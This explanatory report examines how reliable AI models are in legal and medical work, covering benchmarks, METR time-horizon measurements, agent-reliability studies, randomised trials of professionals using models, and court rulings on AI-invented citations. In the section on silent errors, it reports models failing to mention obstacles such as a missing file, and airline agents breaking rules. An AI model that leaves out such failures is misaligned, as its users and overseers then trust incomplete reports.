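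The specialist tools were no more accurate than ChatGPT. They scored six points higher on sources, except when a question needed very recent material, which ChatGPT could find on the open web. When ChatGPT could not find a judgment or statute, it sometimes said so and then answered from memory, and the markers gave it some credit for this. A lawyer might find such an answer useful, provided anyone who copied it into a memo included the warning.

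The lawyers had a lower average score than the AI products but received fewer zeros. They often lost marks because their shorter answers left out part of what the reference answer required. An average doesn't show how marks are spread across questions. Someone who scores 70% on every question has the same average as someone who gets full marks on 70% of the questions and zero on the rest, but the difference would matter to a client.

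A striking claim in the report doesn't fit its overall scores. Vals AI states that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of the questions, by an average of 31 points, and that the lawyers led by an average of 9 points on the questions they won. If those were simple averages over all the questions, the AI products would have led by about 21 points overall (0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9), but they led by between 5 and 9. Vals AI must have calculated the margins on some other basis, so the overall scores are safer to quote.

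Unusual questions also have little effect on the average score. Fourteen of the 200 questions involved the law of more than one jurisdiction, and scores on these were 14 points lower on average, though ChatGPT's did not drop. Because there were so few of them, the extra difficulty lowered the overall score by only about one point. A firm that mostly advises on cross-border matters would learn more from these questions than from the rest of the test.

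The hardest question required a survey of the law in all 50 states. Counsel Stack timed out, and Alexi gave an incomplete summary taken from a secondary source. ChatGPT and the lawyers got the substance right but relied on a few public sources instead of citing the law itself.

The choice of products also limits the comparison. Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that vendors could withdraw their results before publication, and that at least one major vendor did. Earlier that year, according to LawNext (2025), Vals AI had tested products from Thomson Reuters, Harvey and two other companies on tasks such as summarising documents, but none of those four companies appears in the research results. The report therefore can't show whether the tools that Magesh and Surani tested have improved. Vals AI also discloses that some of the companies it tested are its customers.

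Vals AI collected the answers in July 2025, when products ran on much weaker models than today's. The test allowed no follow-up questions, whereas a lawyer would normally ask the client or a colleague what a vague question meant. The results are still good evidence that AI products could already match practising lawyers on self-contained research questions, but weaker evidence about matters that cross borders or depend on context.

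### Exam marks and unusual patients

Models now answer nearly every question correctly on MedQA, a widely used set of medical exam questions, so medical exams are too easy to distinguish between good models. Bedi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that a high score doesn't show whether a model reasons through a case or exploits statistical patterns in its training data. They think this matters because it determines whether the model can handle a patient who doesn't fit a familiar pattern.

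The average could hide a serious weakness of this kind. In the invented example below, 950 of 1,000 patients have typical symptoms of their disease and 50 have unusual ones:

| | Typical patients misdiagnosed | Unusual patients misdiagnosed | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 19 of 950 (2%) | 25 of 50 (50%) | 95.6% |
| Model B | 38 of 950 (4%) | 6 of 50 (12%) | 95.6% |

A hospital that saw only the last column would have no reason to prefer either model. But if its doctors handle typical cases well and want help with puzzling ones, model A would be nearly useless to them.

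A model can also get a medical case wrong because its training text covers a disease out of proportion to the number of patients who have it. *Comparative Error Analysis of GPT-5.2 Reasoning Modes* sorts errors on postgraduate internal medicine questions by the cognitive bias they resemble, and illustrates one type with a young woman who has a mobile breast lump. A model might choose breast cancer, which is prominent and probably over-represented in its training text, although fibroadenoma, a benign growth, is far more common in women of her age.

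In another of its examples, a patient with a history of epilepsy collapses. The heart trace shows complete heart block, in which electrical signals from the upper chambers of the heart fail to reach the lower ones. A model that gives too much weight to the epilepsy may diagnose a seizure and miss the heart block. Doctors make this mistake too, and it is known as anchoring. A doctor who anchored on the epilepsy would get little protection from a second opinion by a model with the same tendency.

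### How long a task a model can finish

An exam question takes a few minutes, but much office work consists of tasks that take hours or days. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of tasks that models can complete. It pays skilled people to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, in human working time, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The model usually finishes several times faster than the person.

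Few employers would accept an assistant that fails half the time, so METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which is much shorter. When GPT-5 came out in 2025, its 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its 80% horizon was 25 minutes, according to METR results reported in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025).

Both figures come from one curve. In the formula that METR (2026) gives, a model's odds of success depend on how the length of the task compares with its 50% horizon:

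odds of success = (h ÷ t)^β

Here h is the 50% horizon, t is the length of the task, and β measures how steeply success declines as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1, or 50%. Success at 80% means odds of 4 to 1, so the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β). GPT-5's two published horizons imply a β of about 0.81, and the rest of its curve follows from that:

| Length of task for a person | GPT-5's chance of success on the curve |
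|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 94% |
| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

Extending the same curve gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute. METR doesn't publish such figures because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could change the result. The half-minute figure therefore reflects the formula more than GPT-5's measured performance. It still shows how quickly the horizon can shrink when a job requires the reliability people expect of, say, a pharmacist.

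The gap between the two horizons has not closed as models have improved. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of just over one hour. Part of this gap comes from the shape of the curve. Opus sometimes failed very easy tasks, and the formula can fit those failures only by flattening the whole curve, which lowers the 80% horizon and raises the 50% one. When a METR researcher changed the data so that Opus succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only turned failures into successes.

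Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that by November 2026 the best public models had reached a 50% horizon of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. The researchers estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. On the coding and optimisation tasks, models usually match or beat the skilled people who tried them.

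The trend in time horizons is more reliable than any single estimate. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Excluding the publicly available tasks, about 15% of the total, reduced the model's estimated horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. The human times are also rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in them as large as the usual difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

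*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks lasting 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for them. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

### From tidy tasks to an ordinary job

METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check, so a horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that a firm can hand over three days of any employee's work. The people who set the human times also had no prior context for the tasks, like a new hire or a freelancer. An employee who already knows the files and the client would often need much less time, so the same model would have a shorter horizon measured against that employee. METR found that models did worse on messier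 tasks, and much worse when people judged the work as a whole instead of using an automatic check.

The November update included some tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Post-training probably explains part of this pattern, because correct answers are harder to reward when success is vague or takes months to become clear.

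Epoch AI tested six current models on its own staff's work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead Epoch's own index of model capabilities. The result concerns one small organisation with demanding research work, but it is among the most recent evidence of its kind, and the tasks were jobs that someone needed done.

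Results for freelance work were similar as of April 2026, when MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (2026) cited findings that AI was failing at more than 95% of remote freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, so that figure is not a reliable estimate of the current failure rate.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the gap between tests and work. He compares 80% horizons (the length of task a model can complete with 80% success) extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report for work inside their own companies. The extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. At OpenAI's ratio, an extrapolated horizon of ten hours would shrink to about 18 minutes.

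These ratios are approximate. The longer horizons are extrapolations rather than METR's own measurements, and the companies' staff presumably choose different tasks from METR's, so the comparison changes several things at once. But noise in the human times alone could not easily explain a gap of more than thirty to one. An office manager has reason to expect a much shorter horizon for ordinary work than the published one, but not to rely on any particular ratio.

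### The same task five times

A model that succeeds on half of a set of tasks might always succeed on the same half and always fail on the rest, or it might have an even chance on each task. In the first case, a firm could learn which tasks to give the model. In the second, it could never be sure that the model would succeed on a given task, but it could run each task several times and keep the best result, as long as someone could recognise it.

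METR tested GPT-5 on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours. The model succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and succeeded in only some attempts on the rest.

Princeton researchers, including Arvind Narayanan, studied this variation in much more detail in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The agents did 165 tasks from GAIA, which involves browsing the web and working with files, and 26 from τ-bench, in which an agent serves airline customers and can change bookings or issue refunds. The other 24 of the original 50 airline tasks were left out because they contained errors, such as wrong answer keys.

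Each agent attempted each task five times. The researchers scored consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts that succeeded, and averaged the scores over all tasks. An agent that succeeds five times gets 1, one that succeeds four times gets 0.36, and one that succeeds three times gets 0.04. Five failures also get 1, because the researchers chose to measure consistency separately from success.

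Consistency was low for every model, including the newest. Where possible, the researchers set the models to pick the most probable token each time, so random sampling alone does not explain the variation. They attribute it to factors such as rounding errors and the load on the company's servers. Reasoning models don't offer that token setting and ran with their defaults.

The consequences depend on how a firm uses the agent. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of completing a task correctly, independently each time. The chance that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 99.97%, which is useful to a programmer who can test each attempt and discard the bad ones. An airline using the agent to process refunds needs every attempt to succeed, because each one involves a different customer's money, and the chance that all five do is only 33%.

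Rabanser and colleagues combined consistency with robustness (how well the agent copes with rephrased instructions, changed data formats and failing tools) and predictability (how well its stated confidence matches its results) into an overall reliability score. Over 24 months of releases, accuracy rose substantially but reliability improved only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where the tasks are more open-ended.

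The separate parts of the score improved unevenly. Agents usually coped with failing tools and reordered data, but many still did worse when the researchers reworded the instructions. Their average confidence came closer to their average success rate. But on GAIA, the newest models' confidence scores were no better at distinguishing completed tasks from failed ones, and some were worse. An agent that reports 80% confidence in every task and succeeds at 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help a supervisor find the 20% that failed.

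The measure is open to some criticism. A model that goes from always failing a task to succeeding half the time becomes less consistent, although most users would call that progress. A third of the consistency score depends on whether the agent takes the same steps each time, and another third on whether it uses similar amounts of time and money. An auditor might value both, but someone who only wants the right refund would not. The researchers acknowledge that their choice of measures is subjective and that two benchmarks cover only a small part of real work. The newest models they tested, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, predate the strongest models of late 2026.

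The low scores for repeated success are harder to dismiss, because they don't depend on how one combines the parts. For the law report, Vals AI submitted each question to each product at least three times to reduce variation, but it published only the combined scores, so readers can't tell whether a tool that answered correctly once would do so again.

### Serious errors and silent ones

On the airline tasks, Rabanser and colleagues also had a language model check whether agents broke rules, for instance by changing a booking without authorisation or failing to verify a customer's identity. The newest models broke far fewer rules than earlier ones, and serious violations were rare. The most common failure for all the models was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

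The researchers weight each violation by severity, from 0.25 for a minor one to 1 for a serious one, and subtract the average per task from 1 to get a safety score. They leave it out of the overall reliability score because averaging it with the other qualities could hide rare disasters. But the safety score is itself an average, so it can hide them too. An agent that breaks a minor rule in 20% of tasks loses 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05. An agent that exposes a customer's private data in 5% of tasks loses 0.05 × 1 = 0.05. Both score 0.95, even though only the second is likely to get the airline sued.

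Some errors don't show up in the finished work. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that its two new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions.

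Long jobs give a model more chances to lose such details. When a model's working text gets too long, software often replaces the earlier part with a summary, and OpenAI acknowledges that each summary can leave out why an attempted fix failed. GPT-6 Astra can instead keep notes in Codex that carry over from one stretch of work to the next. These notes can preserve a record of the failure, but the model still has to report it to the user.

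Suppose an AI agent reviews a company's 200 contracts before a sale and can't open one of the files. If it reports the problem, a junior lawyer can find the file and read it in an afternoon. Otherwise, the buyer gets a polished report on 199 contracts and assumes it covers all 200. A marker who checked every sentence against those 199 contracts would find nothing wrong.

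## Trials of people working with a language model

A flawed report does harm only if its reader trusts it, and "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" warned that readers would trust a model's text too readily because it is fluent. Psychologists had already studied a broader form of this problem in aviation and medicine, which they call automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Since 2023, researchers have run randomised trials in which doctors, law students, consultants and members of the public did the same work with and without a language model. People in these trials accepted bad advice, but they also rejected a great deal of good advice.

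### Doctors who got wrong advice

In the most direct test, researchers planted errors in a model's recommendations. Qazi and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that taught them to evaluate a model's output critically. Each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult GPT-4o's recommendations alongside ordinary references. Half the doctors got the recommendations unchanged, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

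Doctors given the unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given the flawed advice scored 73.3%. Their first-choice diagnoses were right 90.5% and 76.1% of the time, respectively. If both groups did equally well on the three untouched cases, the errors lowered first-choice accuracy on the other three by about 29 percentage points. The trial had no group without a model, so it can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. The flawed advice was also wrong in half the cases, far more often than GPT-4o normally is, which might have made the doctors more suspicious than usual.

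A doctor who agrees with a wrong suggestion might have made the same mistake without it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, measured how often this happens. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients, some with a GPT-4o assistant that displayed possible diagnoses during the conversation. When the assistant was wrong, doctors who could see its suggestion gave a matching diagnosis 55.8% of the time, and doctors who couldn't see it did so 38.8% of the time, presumably because a case that misleads a model often misleads a doctor too. The 17-point difference could be due to chance. Overall, the assistant helped. Doctors included the right diagnosis in a list of up to three in 74.6% of consultations with the assistant and 62.3% without it. At least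 one author works for the company that makes the assistant.

Wrong advice can mislead doctors even without fluent text. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave doctors an AI system that only labelled fictitious patients as more or less sensitive to a treatment. The labels were wrong, and the doctors could see from the treatment results that all the patients responded equally well, but they struggled to learn this. Researchers could test the effect of fluency by giving two groups of doctors the same wrong diagnosis, to one group as a bare label and to the other with a well-written explanation. None of these three studies did that, so they confirm that people accept wrong advice but not that fluency is the reason.

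### Good advice that doctors ignored

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors difficult written cases. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references, and half had only the references. The median scores were 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference small enough to be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial did not measure why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4. They may have written poor prompts, or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impressions.

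GPT-4 is now several generations old, but later trials also found that doctors with a model scored lower than the model alone. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool to Teammate*, customised GPT-4 to work through a case with the doctor, giving either a first or a second opinion. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026), in *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, used GPT-5 with 97 participants, most of them kidney specialists in France. The three trials scored answers differently, so the percentages can be compared only within a row.

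| Trial | Model | Doctors without it | Doctors with it | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | GPT-4 | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Everett and colleagues | customised GPT-4 | 75% | 82% and 85% | 90% |
| Bentegeac and colleagues | GPT-5 | 37% | 58% | 77% |

In the kidney trial, participants with access to AI first named up to three possible diagnoses, then saw GPT-5's suggestion and could revise their list. In 178 instances, their first answer was wrong and GPT-5's was right, but they corrected only 85 of these.

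The 20-point gain in that trial needs careful interpretation because the AI group was right only 25% of the time before it saw the suggestions, compared with 37% for the group that never saw any. Perhaps people put less effort into a first answer when they know they will get another chance. The comparison group also had no references to consult, unlike the doctors in Goh and colleagues' trial.

A written case contains facts that somebody has already collected and chosen because they bear on a single disease. In a clinic, the doctor has to work out what to ask and examine before there is anything to type into a model. It would therefore be hasty to conclude from the last column that the doctors should have left the cases to the model.

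### Patients on their own

Members of the public who ask a language model for medical advice have to decide for themselves which facts to mention. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 British adults medical scenarios to act out, such as a sudden, very severe headache on a night out. Participants had to name the conditions they were considering and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

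When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios, the models named at least one relevant condition 95% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so only 66% to 73% of the time. Participants who used a model included a relevant condition in less than 35% of their final answers, significantly less often than the control group. Participants chose the right course of action about 43% of the time, with no significant difference between those who used a model and those who didn't.

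Much of the information never reached the model. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant began with only part of the relevant facts. The models also gave inconsistent advice. Two people described nearly identical symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. The models mentioned about two conditions per conversation on average. A third of these were right, and participants were hardly better than chance at picking them out.

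Overtrust explains only a little of this, since people often failed to pass on a correct suggestion that was on their screen. The models tested all date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may ask better questions, but a developer would have to test them with real users to find out. Bean and colleagues also tried simulated patients in place of the participants, and the models scored better with them than with real people.

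### Consultants and law students

A model can also make skilled people worse at their own job. The journal article *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell’Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. One task was a business case that required them to combine a spreadsheet with interview notes. The researchers designed it so that GPT-4 would get it wrong. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time. The two groups with GPT-4, one of which also had a short introduction to prompting, were right 60.0% and 70.6% of the time, according to Business Data Solutions' *Dell’Acqua et al. — Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026).

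Consultants who used GPT-4 for creative tasks about launching a product, which it was good at, finished 12% more work and worked 25% faster, and graders rated the quality 40% higher. A current model could probably solve the business case that was also part of the experiment, so the figures are weak evidence about which tasks are risky today. The experiment is still good evidence that people who can do a task unaided may do it worse when a tool gives them a credible wrong answer.

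Trials with law students show how the benefits have changed with newer tools. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) found that GPT-4 made students much faster but improved their legal analysis only slightly and inconsistently. In *AI-Powered Lawyering* (2025), Schwarcz and colleagues tested the reasoning model o1-preview and Vincent, a legal tool that retrieves sources. The 127 students did six tasks each, such as writing to a client or drafting a contract. They did two without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent (Law Quadrangle, 2025). Both tools significantly improved the quality of the work, according to LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025).

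Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports on a further trial with about 100 students. Early use of AI did not reduce their later grasp of the legal principles, despite a common worry that students who rely on a model will understand less law. AI also improved their overall performance by nearly 60%. Students have less experience to draw on than practising lawyers, so the gains and risks may differ in a law firm.

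### A second reader in Kenyan clinics

In most of these trials, the person asks the model for advice. At Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, GPT-4o instead checks the clinicians' work. Most patients there see a clinical officer, who has three years of training and a year's internship. Each time the officer finishes a part of the patient's record, such as the diagnosis, software sends the notes to the model and displays a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can ignore a yellow signal. A red one opens a warning that they must acknowledge, though they can still keep their decision. One officer told Michigan Public (2026) that the tool helped her catch a baby's heart defect she would otherwise have missed.

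Penda and OpenAI tested the tool in early 2025 by giving it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors who didn't know about the tool rated the records of 5,666 visits. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The published figures imply that about 29% of visits had a diagnostic error with the tool, compared with 35% without it.

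Those results come from the second part of the study. In the first month, clinicians often ignored red warnings, and diagnostic errors fell by 6%, which could have been due to chance. Penda then had respected colleagues coach the clinicians and showed each clinician how they ranked in acting on warnings. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red warning dropped to 20%, but stayed at about 40% for clinicians without the tool, whose visits the model checked without showing them the warnings.

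The study has some weaknesses. OpenAI paid for it and took part in the analysis. The raters judged written records, so they could have mistaken better notes for better care. Two doctors who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to feel better eight days later.

An independently led trial then tested whether patients were better off with the tool, enrolling 9,691 patients at 16 Penda clinics (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*). Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinician had the tool and 2.0% of the others. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, but the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 45% lower to 8%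 higher. Because treatment seldom failed in either group, the trial could easily have missed a small benefit. Clinicians with the tool again wrote better notes and treatment plans.

In the same trial, a panel of experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red warning signals, and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate and 4% unsafe or inappropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 20% of cases, partly in 57% and not at all in 23%. The panel thought the clinicians' choice was justified only 28% of the time. Trusting the model too much was evidently not the main problem in these clinics.

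### Why a reviewer may catch little

Organisations often promise to keep "a human in the loop", meaning that a person approves what the model produces. Suppose a model drafts 1,000 letters and 20 contain a serious error. If the reviewer catches 60% of the errors, 8 remain. If she also makes a mistaken change to 1% of the 980 good letters, she adds about 10, so about 18 bad letters go out instead of 20.

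In general,

share of errors after review = e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f

where e is the share of drafts that are wrong, c is the share of those errors the reviewer catches, and f is the share of good drafts she spoils. With a much worse model that gets 200 letters wrong, the same reviewer would cut the errors to 88. Her work removes more than half of the bad model's errors and almost none of the good one's.

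Her skill is also unlikely to stay the same. If 98% of the letters are fine, she can approve one unread and nearly always be right, and after a few weeks she may well start doing so. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises earlier research on automation in aviation, medicine and the military. That research traced skipped checks to limited attention and found that people skip more checks under a heavy mental load. A reviewer may also fail on the same cases as the model. The Spanish family doctors who were not shown the assistant's wrong diagnosis often made the same one themselves.

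The trials cannot show how quickly a reviewer's attention fades, or whether a reviewer would catch one bad letter among fifty at the end of a shift. Qazi and colleagues gave each doctor only six cases, and the kidney specialists had at most ten.

### Source links, first answers and confidence

Developers often add links to sources so that users can check an answer. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) tested this with 46 doctors working in dermatology. Each doctor answered 16 questions alone, then saw an answer and its sources from a system running on the open model Llama-4 Scout. The doctors judged whether each source supported the answer and could then change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones.

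The links were informative. On questions that three doctors had rated, the system was right 93% of the time when most of them found a supporting source and 66% of the time when they didn't. It was therefore sensible to trust supported answers more, but this made the remaining errors harder to resist:

| What the doctor did | Saw a supporting source | Saw none |
|---|---|---|
| Was wrong at first and adopted the system's right answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
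| Was right at first and resisted the system's wrong answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

The second row covers only 48 decisions, and the researchers did not randomly assign which answers had supporting sources. Questions on which a source seems to support a wrong answer may be harder. Still, legal research tools are known to cite real sources that appear to back false statements. These doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of 23 such cases, even though they had to judge every source first.

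Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the model's, but this offers limited protection. Everyone in the kidney trial's AI group answered first, and only 1 of 69 right answers became wrong after a wrong suggestion. The 69 seem to include every answer that was right at first, even those that GPT-5 agreed with, so the low rate may not show that people resisted wrong suggestions. Chanda and colleagues' doctors also answered first and, counted the same way, lost only 23 of 521 right answers. Yet when the system contradicted a right answer with a wrong one, they gave way about a third of the time.

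In Everett and colleagues' trial, doctors did better with the model than with conventional resources whether its opinion came before or after their own, and the order made little difference. *From Tool to Teammate* attributes earlier disappointing results partly to a lack of skill in prompting, and its customised model was meant to reduce the need for that skill. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites an analysis of 52 studies of clinicians working with AI, in which considering the clinician's and the AI's assessments together worked better than passing work from one to the other. Teams outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than expected.

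Training helps people use good advice. In *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a trial with 60 doctors who had taken an AI course, those with a model scored 71.4% and those without one scored 42.6%. But the 22 doctors who received planted errors had also taken a course and still followed bad advice.

The kind of task matters too. GPT-4 hardly improved diagnosis in the 2024 trial. But in *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, 92 doctors answered open-ended questions about how to manage a patient, and those with GPT-4 scored higher. The doctors with GPT-4 also took longer, as *AI Consilium* (2026) notes. It also cites two 2026 meta-analyses in which clinicians with a model diagnosed better on average than those without one. The benefit varied widely between studies, and it may look larger than it is because researchers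 are more likely to publish positive results.

A more radical idea is to divide cases between the system and doctors according to confidence. In a study of 227 radiologists, assistance from an image-reading system, not a language model, brought no average improvement because the radiologists gave its output too little weight. It helped most when the system was confident and the radiologist was unsure, while uncertain advice made the radiologists worse. According to *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, the researcher Pranav Rajpurkar therefore proposed that the system read the cases it is confident about and doctors read the rest, with AI assistance only when they are unsure. This would spare doctors from reviewing hundreds of correct readings, but nobody would catch the system's confident mistakes. It also requires a system that is less confident when it is wrong, and Rabanser and colleagues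 found that the newest language models had not improved at this on open-ended tasks.

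## Errors in real use and who answered for them

The people in these trials knew that researchers would mark their work. In ordinary practice, an error may be found only if an opponent, a judge or a patient happens to notice it. Courts provide the best public record of such errors, because judges usually explain in writing what went wrong and who must pay.

### Two rulings on invented cases

In Mata v. Avianca, a passenger's injury claim against an airline, the passenger's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the airline's lawyers and the court questioned the citations, the passenger's lawyers stood by them and filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In 2023, the judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000 jointly, according to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*. He also made them write to their client and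 to every judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He punished them for defending the fake decisions as well as for citing them.

The judge attached one of the fake cases to his ruling, with a watermark warning against citing it. Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, loaded the fake case's full text and added links to the other fake cases it cited, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). They removed the text within days. Until then, a lawyer searching for the case could have found it there, although only as an appendix to the ruling that exposed it.

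In the leading English ruling, *Frederick Ayinde v The London Borough of Haringey* (2025), the High Court dealt with two cases together. In one, Frederick Ayinde wanted the council to house him while it reviewed its decision that he had no priority need. His barrister, Sarah Forey, cited a High Court case called El Gendi, which does not exist. The reference number she gave belongs to a dispute about a charity's business rates. She also wrote that the Housing Act 1996 requires councils to house people during such a review, when it only allows them to.

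Forey denied using AI. The court concluded that she had either deliberately included fake cases or used AI and denied it untruthfully, Mountford Chambers notes. Either would be contempt of court. The judges still chose not to start contempt proceedings, partly because she was junior and there were questions about her supervision, according to Legal IT Insider's *UK High Court issues guidance on baseline expectations for practitioners using GenAI* (2025). An earlier judge had made her and Haringey Law Centre, which had instructed her, pay the costs they had wasted. He had also referred both to their regulators, 11KBW (2025) reports.

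In the other case, a solicitor relied on legal research that his client had done using public AI tools. The judges did not find contempt, but they referred the solicitor to his regulator, according to Burges Salmon.

The High Court held that lawyers who use AI for research must check the results against authoritative sources, such as the National Archives' free database of judgments, before they advise a client or address a court. The same duty applies to lawyers who rely on someone else's AI research, just as it would if they relied on a trainee's work. The judges also expected heads of chambers and managing partners to take practical steps to prevent misuse, and warned that courts would ask whether they had.

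### More than 2,300 cases

Damien Charlotin, a French legal scholar, maintains a database of court decisions worldwide about AI-generated falsehoods. He had identified 2,334 such decisions by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). A decision usually qualifies only if the court found or implied that a party relied on invented material, though he also includes some decisions in which AI use was alleged but never confirmed.

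About two-thirds of the entries are American. Vaquill, a company that sells legal data, analysed a copy from 12 October. Of 1,492 American entries, 885 (59%) involved people representing themselves and 587 (39%) involved lawyers. Most of the rest concerned judges, experts and prosecutors. Entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024 and 207 in 2025, and had reached 361 for 2026 by the time of the analysis.

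Invented citations are the most common error, followed by misrepresented precedents and false quotations, according to Social Science Space's *A status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which covers decisions up to mid-December 2025. According to a second-hand summary on TheNote, more than half of the errors were authorities that did not exist, and over 80% of the hallucinations were in citations of case law rather than statutes or regulations. One filing often contains several kinds of error. Charlotin's entry for Mata, for example, lists ten fabrications, seven misrepresentations and a false quotation.

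Most of the American lawyers in the database received no professional sanction. Vaquill found one in 116 of the 587 entries and a fine or award of costs in 158, with a median of $3,000. Three recent cases suggest why some lawyers fared much worse than others:

| Case | What the lawyers did after the error | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Couvrette v. Wisnovsky (Oregon, 2025 and 2026) | Deleted the fake cases but kept the statements of law that had rested on them | $110,204, the largest sum in the American entries for lawyers |
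| Fletcher v. Experian (federal appeals court, February 2026) | Did not accept responsibility and was not forthcoming | $2,500 |
| Lnu v. Blanche (federal appeals court, June 2026) | Filed a correction without disclosing the use of AI | $2,500 each and six months' suspension from that court |

In Fletcher and Lnu, the judges wrote that more candour would or might have brought a lighter penalty. The amount of a penalty also depends on the number of fabrications and how much work they caused the other side.

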